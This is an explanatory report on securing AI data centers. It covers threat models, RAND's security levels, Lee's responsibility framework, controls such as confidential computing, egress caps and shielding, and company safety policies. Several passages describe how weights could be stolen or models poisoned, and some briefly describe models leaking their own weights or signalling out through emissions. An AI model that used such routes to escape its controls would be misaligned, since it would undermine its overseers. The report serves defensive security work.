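# AI data center security: technical controls, company policy, government action and how to connect them

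## What an AI data center must protect, and who is responsible

An AI data center is a facility that trains or runs artificial intelligence models on large numbers of specialised chips. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

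Technical controls, company policy and national governance all help protect an AI data center. Technical controls are measures in hardware, software or the building that prevent, limit or detect an attack. Company policy means the binding internal rules and contracts that determine who must apply which controls, when they must apply them, and who may grant exceptions. National governance covers the laws, standards, contracts, licences and services a state uses to influence security. Different people, often in different organisations, handle these three areas, and nothing guarantees that their work fits together.

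Seungmin (Helen) Lee, a fellow at the think tank New America, took up that problem in September 2025 in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*. Lee (2025) argued that the debate about AI data centers had focused on their electricity and neglected their security, and she proposed a framework for dividing up the work of securing them. The framework is easier to judge once the reader knows what a data center contains and who wants what from it.

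### Four zones and a building

The most detailed official description of the inside of an AI data center comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for federal agencies. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from July 2026, takes NIST's four-zone description of the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations and adapts it to AI.

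The computing zone holds servers with accelerators, which are chips that perform many calculations at once, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Very fast links connect the accelerators within and between racks, so tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. The model's weights must be in this zone whenever the model is in use, because the accelerators repeatedly read them from memory to produce an answer. Encrypting the stored file therefore doesn't protect the copy in memory.

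The data storage zone holds training data, snapshots of models saved during training, and finished weights. It takes in data from outside, sometimes in real time while a model is answering a question, and it may also send models and data out.

Users and outside applications connect through the access zone. A gateway receives their requests, routes them to the right servers, and can filter and log traffic in both directions. Separate transfer machines move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson think this zone faces greater risks than the access zone of a scientific supercomputer, which serves fewer unknown users.

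Administrators work from the management zone, where they configure machines, grant permissions and watch for problems. They reach the servers through a management network, separate from the one that carries the AI work, and through a small control processor on each server's motherboard. That processor runs independently of the server's operating system and can change how the machine starts up or install new firmware, the low-level software beneath the operating system. The management network is important to protect because an intruder who uses it to install malicious firmware may keep access even after the operating system and all the software on it are reinstalled.

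All this sits inside a building with fences, guards, a power supply and a cooling plant. Guo and Tomlinson exclude these, along with the supply chain and the staff, and say that a separate effort will cover them. That division is sensible for drafting guidelines, but an attacker may target any of these parts. A facility can also extend beyond its own site. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links data centers with dedicated fibre-optic cable so that several sites can train one model together, and each link is another place to intercept traffic.

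### What attackers want

Theft of the weights gets the most attention because a leading model is expensive to train but cheap to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Those models are now old, but the gap between training and running costs still makes theft attractive. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thought it might be possible to infer this from the weights themselves. Once a thief has both, nobody can monitor or restrict what they do with the model.

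The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND estimated that the largest models are terabytes in size, and an outgoing transfer that large is comparatively easy to notice.

Training data is also a target. It is expensive to collect and organize, and some of it is personal or medical information that the law protects. An attacker may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities without entering the building. In a distillation attack, the attacker sends the model huge numbers of ordinary-looking queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. The gateway in the access zone is the natural place to detect this.

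The methods behind a model are harder to guard than any file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the 2024 report, examines the theft of techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. It reports that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds later, but only with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A method may also be brief enough to leak in an overheard phone call. Much of this knowledge is in the heads and on the laptops of researchers who may never enter a data center, so even a perfectly secure facility would protect only part of it.

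Sabotage damages a model in place. An attacker can add false examples to the training data, or alter the weights so that the model misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by disturbing a GPU's memory. Sabotage may be hard to recognise in a facility of this size, because hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and some defective chips return wrong answers without warning. A deliberate error could presumably be mistaken for one of these faults for some time.

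The crudest aim is to interrupt service. Attackers can flood a model with requests that take a lot of computation to answer, or they can physically attack the building, which encryption does not prevent. In March 2026 drones hit data centers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the Middle East and caused temporary outages, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). AWS confirmed structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The same analysis notes that disabling cooling, transformers or generators can be enough to take a large cluster of computers offline.

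Insiders could also pursue some of these aims. Guo and Tomlinson worry about employees, contractors and administrators who abuse their access, and they now also count AI agents, which act with some autonomy inside the system, as insiders. Lee lists "self-exfiltration", in which a model deceives its users and leaks its own weights.

### Five parties

Responsibility for all this falls on five parties, though one company may play several of the parts.

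The chip maker designs the accelerators and their firmware, and everyone else depends on it to fix flaws in them. Lee notes that Nvidia announced seven new vulnerabilities in January 2025, three of them high-severity. The operator runs the data center's building, networks and administrator accounts. The developer trains and owns the model. The customer sends prompts and data to the model, or rents machines to run its own work. Google is both a chip maker and a developer, since it designs TPUs and trains models. A developer that rents computing power relies on an operator whose staff it did not hire.

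Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among customers, model owners and operators. Customers want their data kept private. Model owners want to stop anyone from copying or tampering with the weights, including the operator whose machines hold them. Operators have to protect the facility from the code their tenants bring in. Tenants may share a chip, and if the system doesn't clear the chip's memory between jobs, the next tenant may find remnants of the last one's data. All three parties also trust hardware that is usually made by someone else.

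Unlike the other parties, states are involved in both attack and defence. Foreign states are the most dangerous attackers, while the home state can set rules, buy services, and supply intelligence and vetting that no company has. The home state also has its own interest in keeping data centers running. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* treats the uninterrupted supply of computing power as a matter of national security, now that the US government and military are building AI into their own systems. The parties' interests sometimes conflict, but they all need to specify how strong a facility's defences should be, and against whom.

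### A scale for attackers and defences

RAND's 2024 report defines five classes of attacker by the effort they can put into a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop the class of attacker with the same number.

| Level | Attacker that the level should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
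| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person with existing tools, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access and far fewer resources |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
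| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart its attacker, but it is more cautious about SL5, where one "could plausibly" claim that the system thwarts most operations by attackers at that level. The step from SL3 to SL4 matters a great deal in practice, because RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year.

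RAND arrived at the levels by listing 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery to a military takeover of the site. It looked for a real case of each technique and, for the few without direct evidence, gave a similar case instead. It then asked some of the 32 experts it interviewed to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely one operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique against an average technology company. RAND assigned the defence against each technique to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1. Eight of the 38 techniques were rated likely infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states, so a company that has worried only about criminals may not have considered them.

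The levels are cumulative. The attack routes are independent of one another, so spending more on software security does not stop an attacker from walking through an unguarded door or bribing an employee.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, argued about details at SL3, and disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND calls its lists of measures neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. In 2024 it also judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since described a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, with limited connectivity and fixed software. The design is still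 some way from a working facility that faces real adversaries.

The scale is also narrower than its name suggests, because the 2024 report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A facility at SL4 might still have a poisoned model or an unprotected cooling plant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for methods, with 44 attack vectors, and they accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. A statement that a company "is at SL3" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which assets that level covers.

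### Lee's framework

RAND wrote its measures for AI developers and left governments outside its scope. NIST's publication is voluntary for private companies. Neither assigns duties across all the parties, a gap that Lee's framework addresses.

She sorts the problem into six layers of security:

- **Hardware and compute:** the chips, including attacks that read secrets from a processor's sounds or electromagnetic emissions.
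- **Network and storage:** among other things, floods of traffic that overload a service.
- **Model and data:** the weights and the training data, and so ransomware and poisoning as well as theft.
- **Software and application:** the programs that run in the facility, many of them from outside suppliers.
- **Physical access:** people who get into the building, including those with a right to be there.
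- **Geopolitical:** state-sponsored hackers, components from a rival country's factories, and the choice to build abroad.

The layers overlap on purpose. For instance, training data belongs to three of them, since a hacker might copy it over the network, an intruder might carry it out of the building, and a foreign state might want it for its own AI programme. Lee groups assets by how they are exposed, whereas NIST groups them by location. She gives power and cooling no layer of their own, although she counts them among the five main components of any data center. The strikes on AWS suggest that this is a weakness.

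Each layer then needs three approaches, which she calls technical, corporate policy and national governance, making a grid of eighteen combinations. Her four recommendations follow from this grid. She recommends closing the gaps between the three approaches by charting which threats affect which layer, and implementing the research and standards that already exist for technical requirements. Company policies should require technical measures across all six layers, and governments should concentrate on giving operators reasons to meet the technical requirements and adopt the policies. The state's rewards and penalties would lead operators to write rules that oblige staff to install the controls.

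Lee drew on more than 100 sources and five expert interviews, which is a fair basis for a framework of who should do what. She did not test whether operators that follow the framework suffer fewer or less serious breaches, and she offers no before-and-after comparison. Whether dividing responsibilities this way makes a facility safer remains an open question.

Lee's view that the technical needs are "generally well known", and that the remaining work therefore lies mostly with companies and governments, seems right for the lower levels of RAND's scale. It is much less clear for SL4 and SL5, where RAND's own experts could not agree on what would be enough. Those are the levels that matter for the state-backed attackers who worry Lee most. Nearly a year after her report, Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards, guidelines or best practices specific to AI data centers.

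The framework is clearest for the software and application layer, the only one that Lee takes through all three approaches in her text. The threat there is flawed or malicious code from a supplier. Guo and Tomlinson give a real example from December 2022, when attackers targeted PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious add-on named torchtriton.

In Lee's example, the technical step is to write code securely or to test it by having specialists attack it as an intruder would. Company policy then allows only tested software in the data centers and requires a source code audit before deployment, so that a hurried engineer cannot skip the step. The government accepts an operator as a contractor only if it follows Secure by Design or uses software that comes with a bill of materials. Secure by Design is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's approach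 to building security in from the start, and a bill of materials lists the software's components. An operator that wants government business therefore has a commercial reason to adopt the testing policy.

The chain has a gap because the state's condition is not the same as the company's rule. A bill of materials would help an operator quickly find which of its machines had torchtriton on them, but it lists what a program contains and is no evidence that anyone tested it. An operator could supply the list and win the contract without ever carrying out the audit. An operator that doesn't want government contracts could ignore the whole arrangement.

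## Technical controls inside the data center

Each technical control in an AI data center protects only some routes into or out of the facility, so operators have to combine them. Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft lists possible remedies for threats to the computing equipment. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI developers, government and data center companies. The draft, still at version 0.1, concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips.

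### The gateway and its logs

The gateway guards against abuse of the model's ordinary interface. It checks who is calling, counts the tokens each customer uses, limits the rate of requests, and filters prompts and answers. Rate limits reduce the impact of a flood of compute-heavy queries. Filters screen for prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that overrides the model's original instructions. Guo and Tomlinson also warn of attackers who send repeated queries to map what a model can do, or who gradually vary their inputs until they get past its safeguards.

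Distillation is harder to catch because each query may look legitimate. Guo and Tomlinson propose first logging queries and the model's responses, so that analysts can look for suspicious patterns across many requests. They would also have an AI system assess prompts before the model answers them. An attacker who spreads the queries over many accounts and several months would presumably still be hard to spot.

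Older methods of protecting web services don't transfer well to AI services. A conventional web service accepts narrow, structured requests, so its software can check whether a user may open a particular record or call a particular function. Prompts are long and open-ended, and Guo and Tomlinson find that such checks often fall short. Ordinary mistakes such as weak authentication, forgotten interfaces and wrong settings also remain among the main vulnerabilities of AI gateways.

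All this checking takes time and computing power, and the logs themselves hold sensitive data. The facility's speed and complexity also make monitoring difficult. Guo and Tomlinson want automatic, real-time logging wherever anyone handles data, without slowing the computation, but this is hard to build.

The gateway also does little about an intruder who is already inside. A tenant's code normally runs in a virtual machine or a container, which are software partitions that let several customers share one server. In a breakout attack, the code escapes its partition and reaches the server underneath. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, which means designing the system on the assumption that breaches will happen and continually checking every user, device and program, even those on the internal network. They write that this prevents an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising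 one component. That seems too strong, because a compromised component that has a legitimate reason to read the weights will pass the checks.

One proposal is to have a person give final approval for the most consequential steps, such as putting a new model into service. Thiergart and colleagues go further and would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights. This slows routine work but means that one bribed employee can't authorise such an operation alone.

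### The management network and firmware

When the management network is isolated, customers' programs and the public internet cannot reach it, and administrators can enter only through a few guarded points. Without that isolation, an attacker could try to reach the control processor on every server's motherboard. Guo and Tomlinson cite flaws in these processors, including leaked passwords, insecure interfaces that give full remote access, and ways to get from the processor into the server itself.

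Attackers could also send stolen weights out through the management network, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that drew on 21 experts. An operator that monitors only the main network could miss the theft.

Isolation makes maintenance less convenient, because an engineer who could once have fixed a server from home at night may have to travel to the site or use a slower approved route. It also doesn't stop an administrator who abuses legitimate access, or an attacker who has stolen that administrator's credentials and got through one of the guarded points.

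Firmware needs separate protection because graphics processors, network cards and storage controllers each run their own firmware. Malicious firmware can remain even after the hard drive is replaced. Guo and Tomlinson see two likely ways to plant it in the software that starts a server. An attacker can break into the control processor, or rent a whole physical server from a cloud company that allows it and use the access that comes with it.

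The defence is to check a digital signature before the firmware runs. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators to accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and to verify the signature with keys embedded in the chip at the factory. This must hold even when an attacker fully controls the server around the accelerator. They consider the check essential because firmware carries out most of the chip's other protections, so an attacker who could change it could switch off the encryption and the memory isolation.

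Signed firmware can still contain flaws, because the signature only proves who issued it. The check also fails if someone steals the manufacturer's signing key. When someone finds a flaw, the operator has to wait for the manufacturer's fix and then take expensive machines out of service to install it. That delay has become more dangerous. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between a flaw's publication and its first confirmed use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018, and they expect AI to help attackers work even faster.

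### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing keeps decrypted model weights in a hardware-protected area while an accelerator works on them, so the machine's operator can't read them. In a white paper on running models this way, Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two purposes, protecting the customer's data and protecting the model.

1. The manufacturer builds an identity key into the chip, in a component that software cannot alter. This component is the hardware root of trust, and everything later depends on it.
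2. When the machine starts, the root of trust checks the first piece of software before letting it run, and further checks follow as more software loads. The chip records a measurement, a kind of digital fingerprint, of what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs these measurements with a protected key and sends them to whoever controls the weights. This signed report is attestation. The recipient compares the measurements with those of approved versions.
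4. If they match, the recipient releases the key that decrypts the model. Nvidia describes this order in its own system, where the environment must prove its integrity before it receives any secrets.
5. The machine decrypts the weights only inside the protected area. In the arrangement that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes, the weights cross from the central processor to the GPU in encrypted form. The GPU decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls close to the server's operating system and to cloud administrators.

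A developer can run its model on a machine that belongs to someone else. In a reference design from Nvidia, the developer keeps exclusive control of the model's weights even when the machine is on the customer's premises. The customer decides what inputs to send, where the outputs go, and what the system may log. Both parties can check evidence that the machine is running the approved software, and an auditor could use the same evidence.

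This resolves much of the trust dilemma among customers, model owners and operators, but it conflicts with the defence against distillation. If customers can refuse logging, the developer loses some of the records that would reveal someone copying the model through its answers. The developer and the customer have to settle in their contract what can be logged.

Confidential computing also slows the machine somewhat, because data must be encrypted and decrypted whenever it enters or leaves the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues want the links between chips encrypted too, which would add to the slowdown when thousands of accelerators constantly exchange data. Engineers also can't inspect memory when something goes wrong.

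The protection has several gaps. Attestation shows that a machine runs the approved software, but it doesn't detect flaws in that software. The security company Irregular explains that, inside the protected area, the model works on unencrypted data and weights. A mistake there can expose both.

Thiergart and colleagues find that current accelerators fall short of SL5. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment in the central processor. If an attacker breaks that environment, the accelerator has no defense of its own. The researchers want the accelerator to control its own memory and deny the rest of the server access to it, no matter who runs the server.

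Vendors also exclude physical attacks, such as opening a server and attaching a probe, from their commercial threat models, the lists of dangers that a product is supposed to withstand. That leaves a large gap for a model owner who is worried about the operator, since the operator's staff can reach the machines. The gap also matters in rented space. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out that American and Chinese companies sometimes lease space in the same building, where an attacker could plant a device nearby or alter hardware. Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly with a mechanism that erases secrets when it detects interference.

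A subtler weakness is the composition attack. Even if a system checks that each operation is legitimate, an attacker who controls the server may be able to run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. To prevent this, the firmware can verify the whole sequence as well as the individual steps. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this and also removes the owner's need to trust the central processor. Another remedy is to merge many small operations into larger ones that engineers have shown to be safe, including in combination. This avoids waiting for the chip maker but is more complicated for the developer. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether either method is practical for training and research.

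Developers that use several makes of chip face uneven protection, and model weights that run on all of them are only as safe as they are on the least secure one. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter piece by elsiejang1, reported that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. That may have changed, and a newsletter is weaker evidence than Google's own documents.

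*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that confidential computing was not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a more radical alternative called a secure weight module. This tamper-resistant device would store the weights and perform all the computation inside its own boundary. It would have no general-purpose software and only a minimal interface for requests. That would remove many of the weaknesses described above, but the module is still a proposal.

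### Limits on outgoing data

Someone who gets past the earlier controls still has to move the weights out of the building. An egress limit slows the theft, even if nobody notices it, by capping how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the computers inside that area can't raise it.

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. The last column estimates how much ordinary text the same connection could carry, assuming six bytes a word and no overhead.

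| Speed of outgoing connection | Time to copy the model | Words of text per second |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | about 2 billion |
| 1 megabit a second | about 93 days | about 21,000 |
| 100 kilobits a second | about 2.5 years | about 2,100 |

The cap can't be zero, because people have to receive the model's answers, and a thief can exploit whatever bandwidth it allows, for instance by disguising pieces of the weights as answers. If 100 researchers each receive text at 20 words a second, they need about 96 kilobits a second in total, which fits under the strictest cap in the table. A public service that sends 100,000 answers at once at the same speed needs 96 megabits a second, and a thief could use that much bandwidth to copy out the whole model in about 23 hours. Egress limits therefore suit an internal research facility much better than a popular chatbot.

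Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Where it isn't, the operator needs other controls. To save bandwidth, they suggest moving systems that use a lot of data inside the protected area, sending out summaries of results, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model could also send out a short plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

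A slow theft can still succeed. IAPS notes that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years, so a cap that gives the defender 93 days may not be enough. A thief willing to accept a less precise copy, at 4 bits per parameter, could halve every time in the table. The operator has to watch for the theft while the cap slows it, so Thiergart and colleagues add a running account of outgoing data, analysis of traffic patterns, and searches for data hidden inside innocent-looking files. They set no figure for the cap, which has to depend on the model's size and how long it needs protection.

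The egress cap must also cover every way out, including the management network and any covert channel. It does not protect copies kept elsewhere. *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that some researchers still had weights on their own hardware and laptops, a practice the speaker expected to decline. The cap works for weights because nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers, as IAPS points out. It does little to protect training methods or to stop distillation, which uses the model's answers that the cap lets through.

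### Shielding against emissions

A computer's power use, timing and electromagnetic radiation vary with what it is calculating. In a side-channel attack, someone measures these signals to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Lee cites an attack from early 2025 called TPUXtract, which used signals leaking from a TPU to work out details of the model running on it.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend protections modeled on those in the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Shielding around the room keeps radio signals in, and equipment on the power supply stops eavesdroppers from picking up information through the power line. Racks that hold model weights get a second layer of shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across most of the range from long radio waves to microwaves. One reason they give is that an advanced AI model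 could deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send a message out.

Much of the inconvenience of a shielded facility falls on the people who work there, who have almost no windows and can't bring in wireless devices or use cameras, microphones or video calls. Builders must include the shielding in the original design, because every pipe, vent and cable that passes through the wall is a possible leak.

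Shielding works best against an attacker who only listens. *ShieldBypass* (2026) reports what it calls the first experimental demonstration that one kind of leakage persists under shielding when the attacker actively probes the device. The attacker sends a signal towards the device and studies the reflection, which varies with the device's electrical properties as it works. The same shielding had suppressed ordinary emissions. The experiments concern electronic devices in general, and an attacker would also have to get a probe close enough to a rack in a guarded building. Still, a high decibel rating alone doesn't show that a shielded rack is safe against a capable attacker.

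It is also hard to judge how vulnerable AI chips are to side-channel attacks. IAPS considers them probably poorly defended, and notes that chip makers' secrecy about their designs hinders independent researchers. An operator may therefore be paying for extensive shielding without knowing which leaks matter most.

### Checking hardware before it is installed

All these controls depend on hardware that no one has tampered with. In a hardware supply chain attack, someone alters equipment before it reaches the data center, perhaps to plant a backdoor or a means of sabotage. The target can be an accelerator, a cable, or part of the power or cooling system. Guo and Tomlinson argue that the rush for AI equipment has led to a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain.

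Chinese-made parts cause particular concern because a rival state has influence over the factories. IAPS regards them as especially risky, though it adds that parts made elsewhere may also be open to tampering. Lee writes that Chinese companies are the only makers of many data center components, including most of the transformer substations that power systems depend on. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a report that describes how one attack, costing as little as $20,000, could put a $2 billion data center out of action for six months to a year. Outsiders can't check that estimate because the report redacts the details of the attack. Slow delivery of replacement parts is a separate risk, which the report predicts China will deliberately make worse.

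Thiergart and colleagues want operators to keep an inventory of their suppliers, examine critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests, and look for counterfeits. Before accepting a shipment of accelerators, the operator should test a sample to confirm that memory isolation works, that attestation gives valid reports and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These checks take time, and the industry wants its chips running immediately. Operators also have to negotiate with chip makers years ahead, because designers must build security features into the silicon before production starts.

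Testing a sample of chips from a large delivery won't find a single altered chip unless it is in the sample. Tests also can't prove that a chip has no hidden function. Guo and Tomlinson report that many chips with accidental defects pass manufacturing tests, and a saboteur would try to avoid detection. They describe how Google combines software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to catch chips that silently return wrong answers. These methods might also catch some sabotage, but a chip that computes correctly while leaking secrets would pass. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. Buying from several suppliers reduces this danger, but some parts may not have more than one supplier.

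Data and software also come from outside. Guo and Tomlinson note that in 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge planted malicious code in legitimate repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat incoming data rather like incoming hardware. It waits in a physically separate staging area while automated systems screen it, and people review what the systems flag. The screening is the weak point because nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data poisoned by a sophisticated attacker.

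### The SL5 Task Force's enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues combine these controls into one design. The developer trains, studies and uses its models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. This network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves, which hold every system that reads the protected weights directly. The egress limit applies at the edge of each enclave, so an intruder who reaches the wider network would still have to extract the weights slowly across a closely monitored boundary.

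Only code that engineers have tested and signed can run inside an enclave, so researchers run experiments in restricted environments on the wider network, with no direct access to the weights. The design is meant for a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and for which internal work is worth more than sales to customers. It can therefore omit a public gateway and avoid the large flow of answers that makes it difficult to limit egress.

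Each enclave must stay inside a single building. The wider network may reach other sites, even an office in San Francisco, if every site meets the same physical standards. Each link between sites must pass through two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Enclaves in different buildings have no direct network connection. If staff need to move more data between them than the egress limit allows, they must carry it on encrypted storage devices.

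That rule would make it much harder to train a model across several sites. The sites normally have to exchange gradients, the numbers that tell each one how to adjust its copy of the weights, continually over fast links like those Microsoft has built between its data centers. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They offer one idea they call speculative, which is that some kinds of training might manage with a single exchange a day, carried by hand. A developer that can't find enough electricity for one enormous site may find this the hardest rule in the draft to accept.

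The draft also largely postpones dealing with AI models that might try to copy themselves out or sabotage research, which it classes as a kind of insider threat. Many of its defences against states would hinder such models too, but this version contains no measures designed specifically for them.

### RAND's inference data center

In August 2026, RAND took on the narrower task of designing a secure inference data center, which only runs finished models. It needs none of the freedom to experiment that the SL5 Task Force tries to preserve. The designers could therefore reduce the number of targets for attackers by leaving out functions the job didn't require.

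The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions connected by data diodes, which are devices that let data travel in one direction only. An attacker who sends something malicious through a diode gets no reply over the same link. Questions still have to enter the facility and answers still have to leave, and one-way links can't by themselves distinguish an answer from a piece of the model's weights. The rules for passing messages between partitions presumably have to make that distinction, and RAND wants to verify those rules formally.

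Formal verification proves mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. The proof covers every case the specification describes, while ordinary testing may miss the one an attacker finds. The guarantee depends on a correct specification and on hardware that behaves as the proof assumes. Formal verification is also laborious, which is one reason to keep the design small and avoid changing the software once it is finished.

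Earlier in the year, Steve Comer of RAND and the consultant William Young described similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They first identified the losses an AI data center must avoid, then considered particular attacks and controls. They repeatedly cut unnecessary steps and features. Their facility would tolerate delays and run intermittently, with fixed software, no networking, tight limits on what anyone may bring in, and as few people on site as possible. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside", which is a fairly direct challenge to the way most companies work.

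RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design might suit an emergency service that runs one carefully approved model for a long time, but it would not suit a company that updates its chatbot every few weeks. RAND also says builders could start today with proven technology, though it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

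### Are the technical needs "generally well known"?

Lee based this claim on RAND's 2024 security levels and on an outline by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, of the measures needed to reach SL4. The claim holds up well if it means that experts can name the main kinds of control. Signed firmware, isolated networks, shielding and limits on outgoing data are familiar, and the 2026 designs rely heavily on them.

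Thiergart and colleagues leave open how strong some controls should be, including how low to set the egress cap, how much shielding a rack needs, and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. They also ask whether encryption devices certified for ordinary commercial use are good enough, or whether private companies need the kind reserved for the US government and its contractors. Builders need answers before they can order the equipment. More testing and access to government expertise could settle many of these questions, and on these points Lee is only somewhat early.

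Other open questions are more serious because no dependable method exists yet. Thiergart and colleagues say that fully protecting models from poisoned data will take research breakthroughs. They don't know whether any long-distance network link can withstand attack by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They are also unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for the Task Force's goal of giving developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Lee recommends that operators implement existing research, but they can't do this for problems that research hasn't yet solved.

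IAPS lists side-channel attacks, hardware supply chain attacks and the covert removal of weights as neglected attacks. It wants governments to fund research into all three, which also suggests that the remedies are not ready. The attacks are already known, and Lee's report discusses them all, but IAPS thinks they need urgent work because they involve features unique to AI hardware, take the skills of a state to carry out, or require defences split among several vendors. Lee also doubts whether an air gap would stop a model that tried to leak its own weights.

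RAND's inference data center is the best evidence for Lee's position. If RAND is right that it can be built with proven technology, the technical needs are largely known even at SL5, at least for an operator willing to run fixed software with few connections and few people on site. But most developers want to train new models, change their code daily and serve millions of customers. The draft standard still lacks some of the most important specifications for those developers.

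## Company policies that turn controls into obligations

An operator can install a two-person approval system and still let a busy engineer switch it off. Company policy should prevent that by making the control compulsory, making a named person responsible for it, and deciding in advance what happens if it isn't ready. The companies that build the most capable models set such rules mainly through frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards, including security, to what a model can do. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, helped to develop the idea of these frameworks, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them.

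### How a policy works, from trigger to pause

The basic form of these policies is a condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which announced a new version in February 2026, calls it "if-then". If a model exceeds a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft. An asset's value can also trigger stricter safeguards. Under the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each organisation designates the models that need the highest protection. The rules also cover research that would help a rival build similar models, incoming data that could poison the designated models, and outputs that could help someone copy them.

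Someone has to decide whether the trigger applies, and test results often leave room for doubt. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, though it still published a report on the risk of sabotage. Both companies seem to lean towards caution, but the people making the judgement work for the company that wants to release the model.

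The policy must also specify how much protection the trigger requires. An early version of METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy, set RAND's SL3 as the minimum and required more for models that posed greater risks. A company can instead list particular controls, which are easy to check but go out of date. Anthropic began with lists, but in October 2024 it replaced many of the specifics with general standards. Since February 2026 it has preferred to ask for a strong argument that the risk from future models is contained, because it found lists too rigid. Each change gave its engineers more freedom but left outsiders with fewer specific requirements to check.

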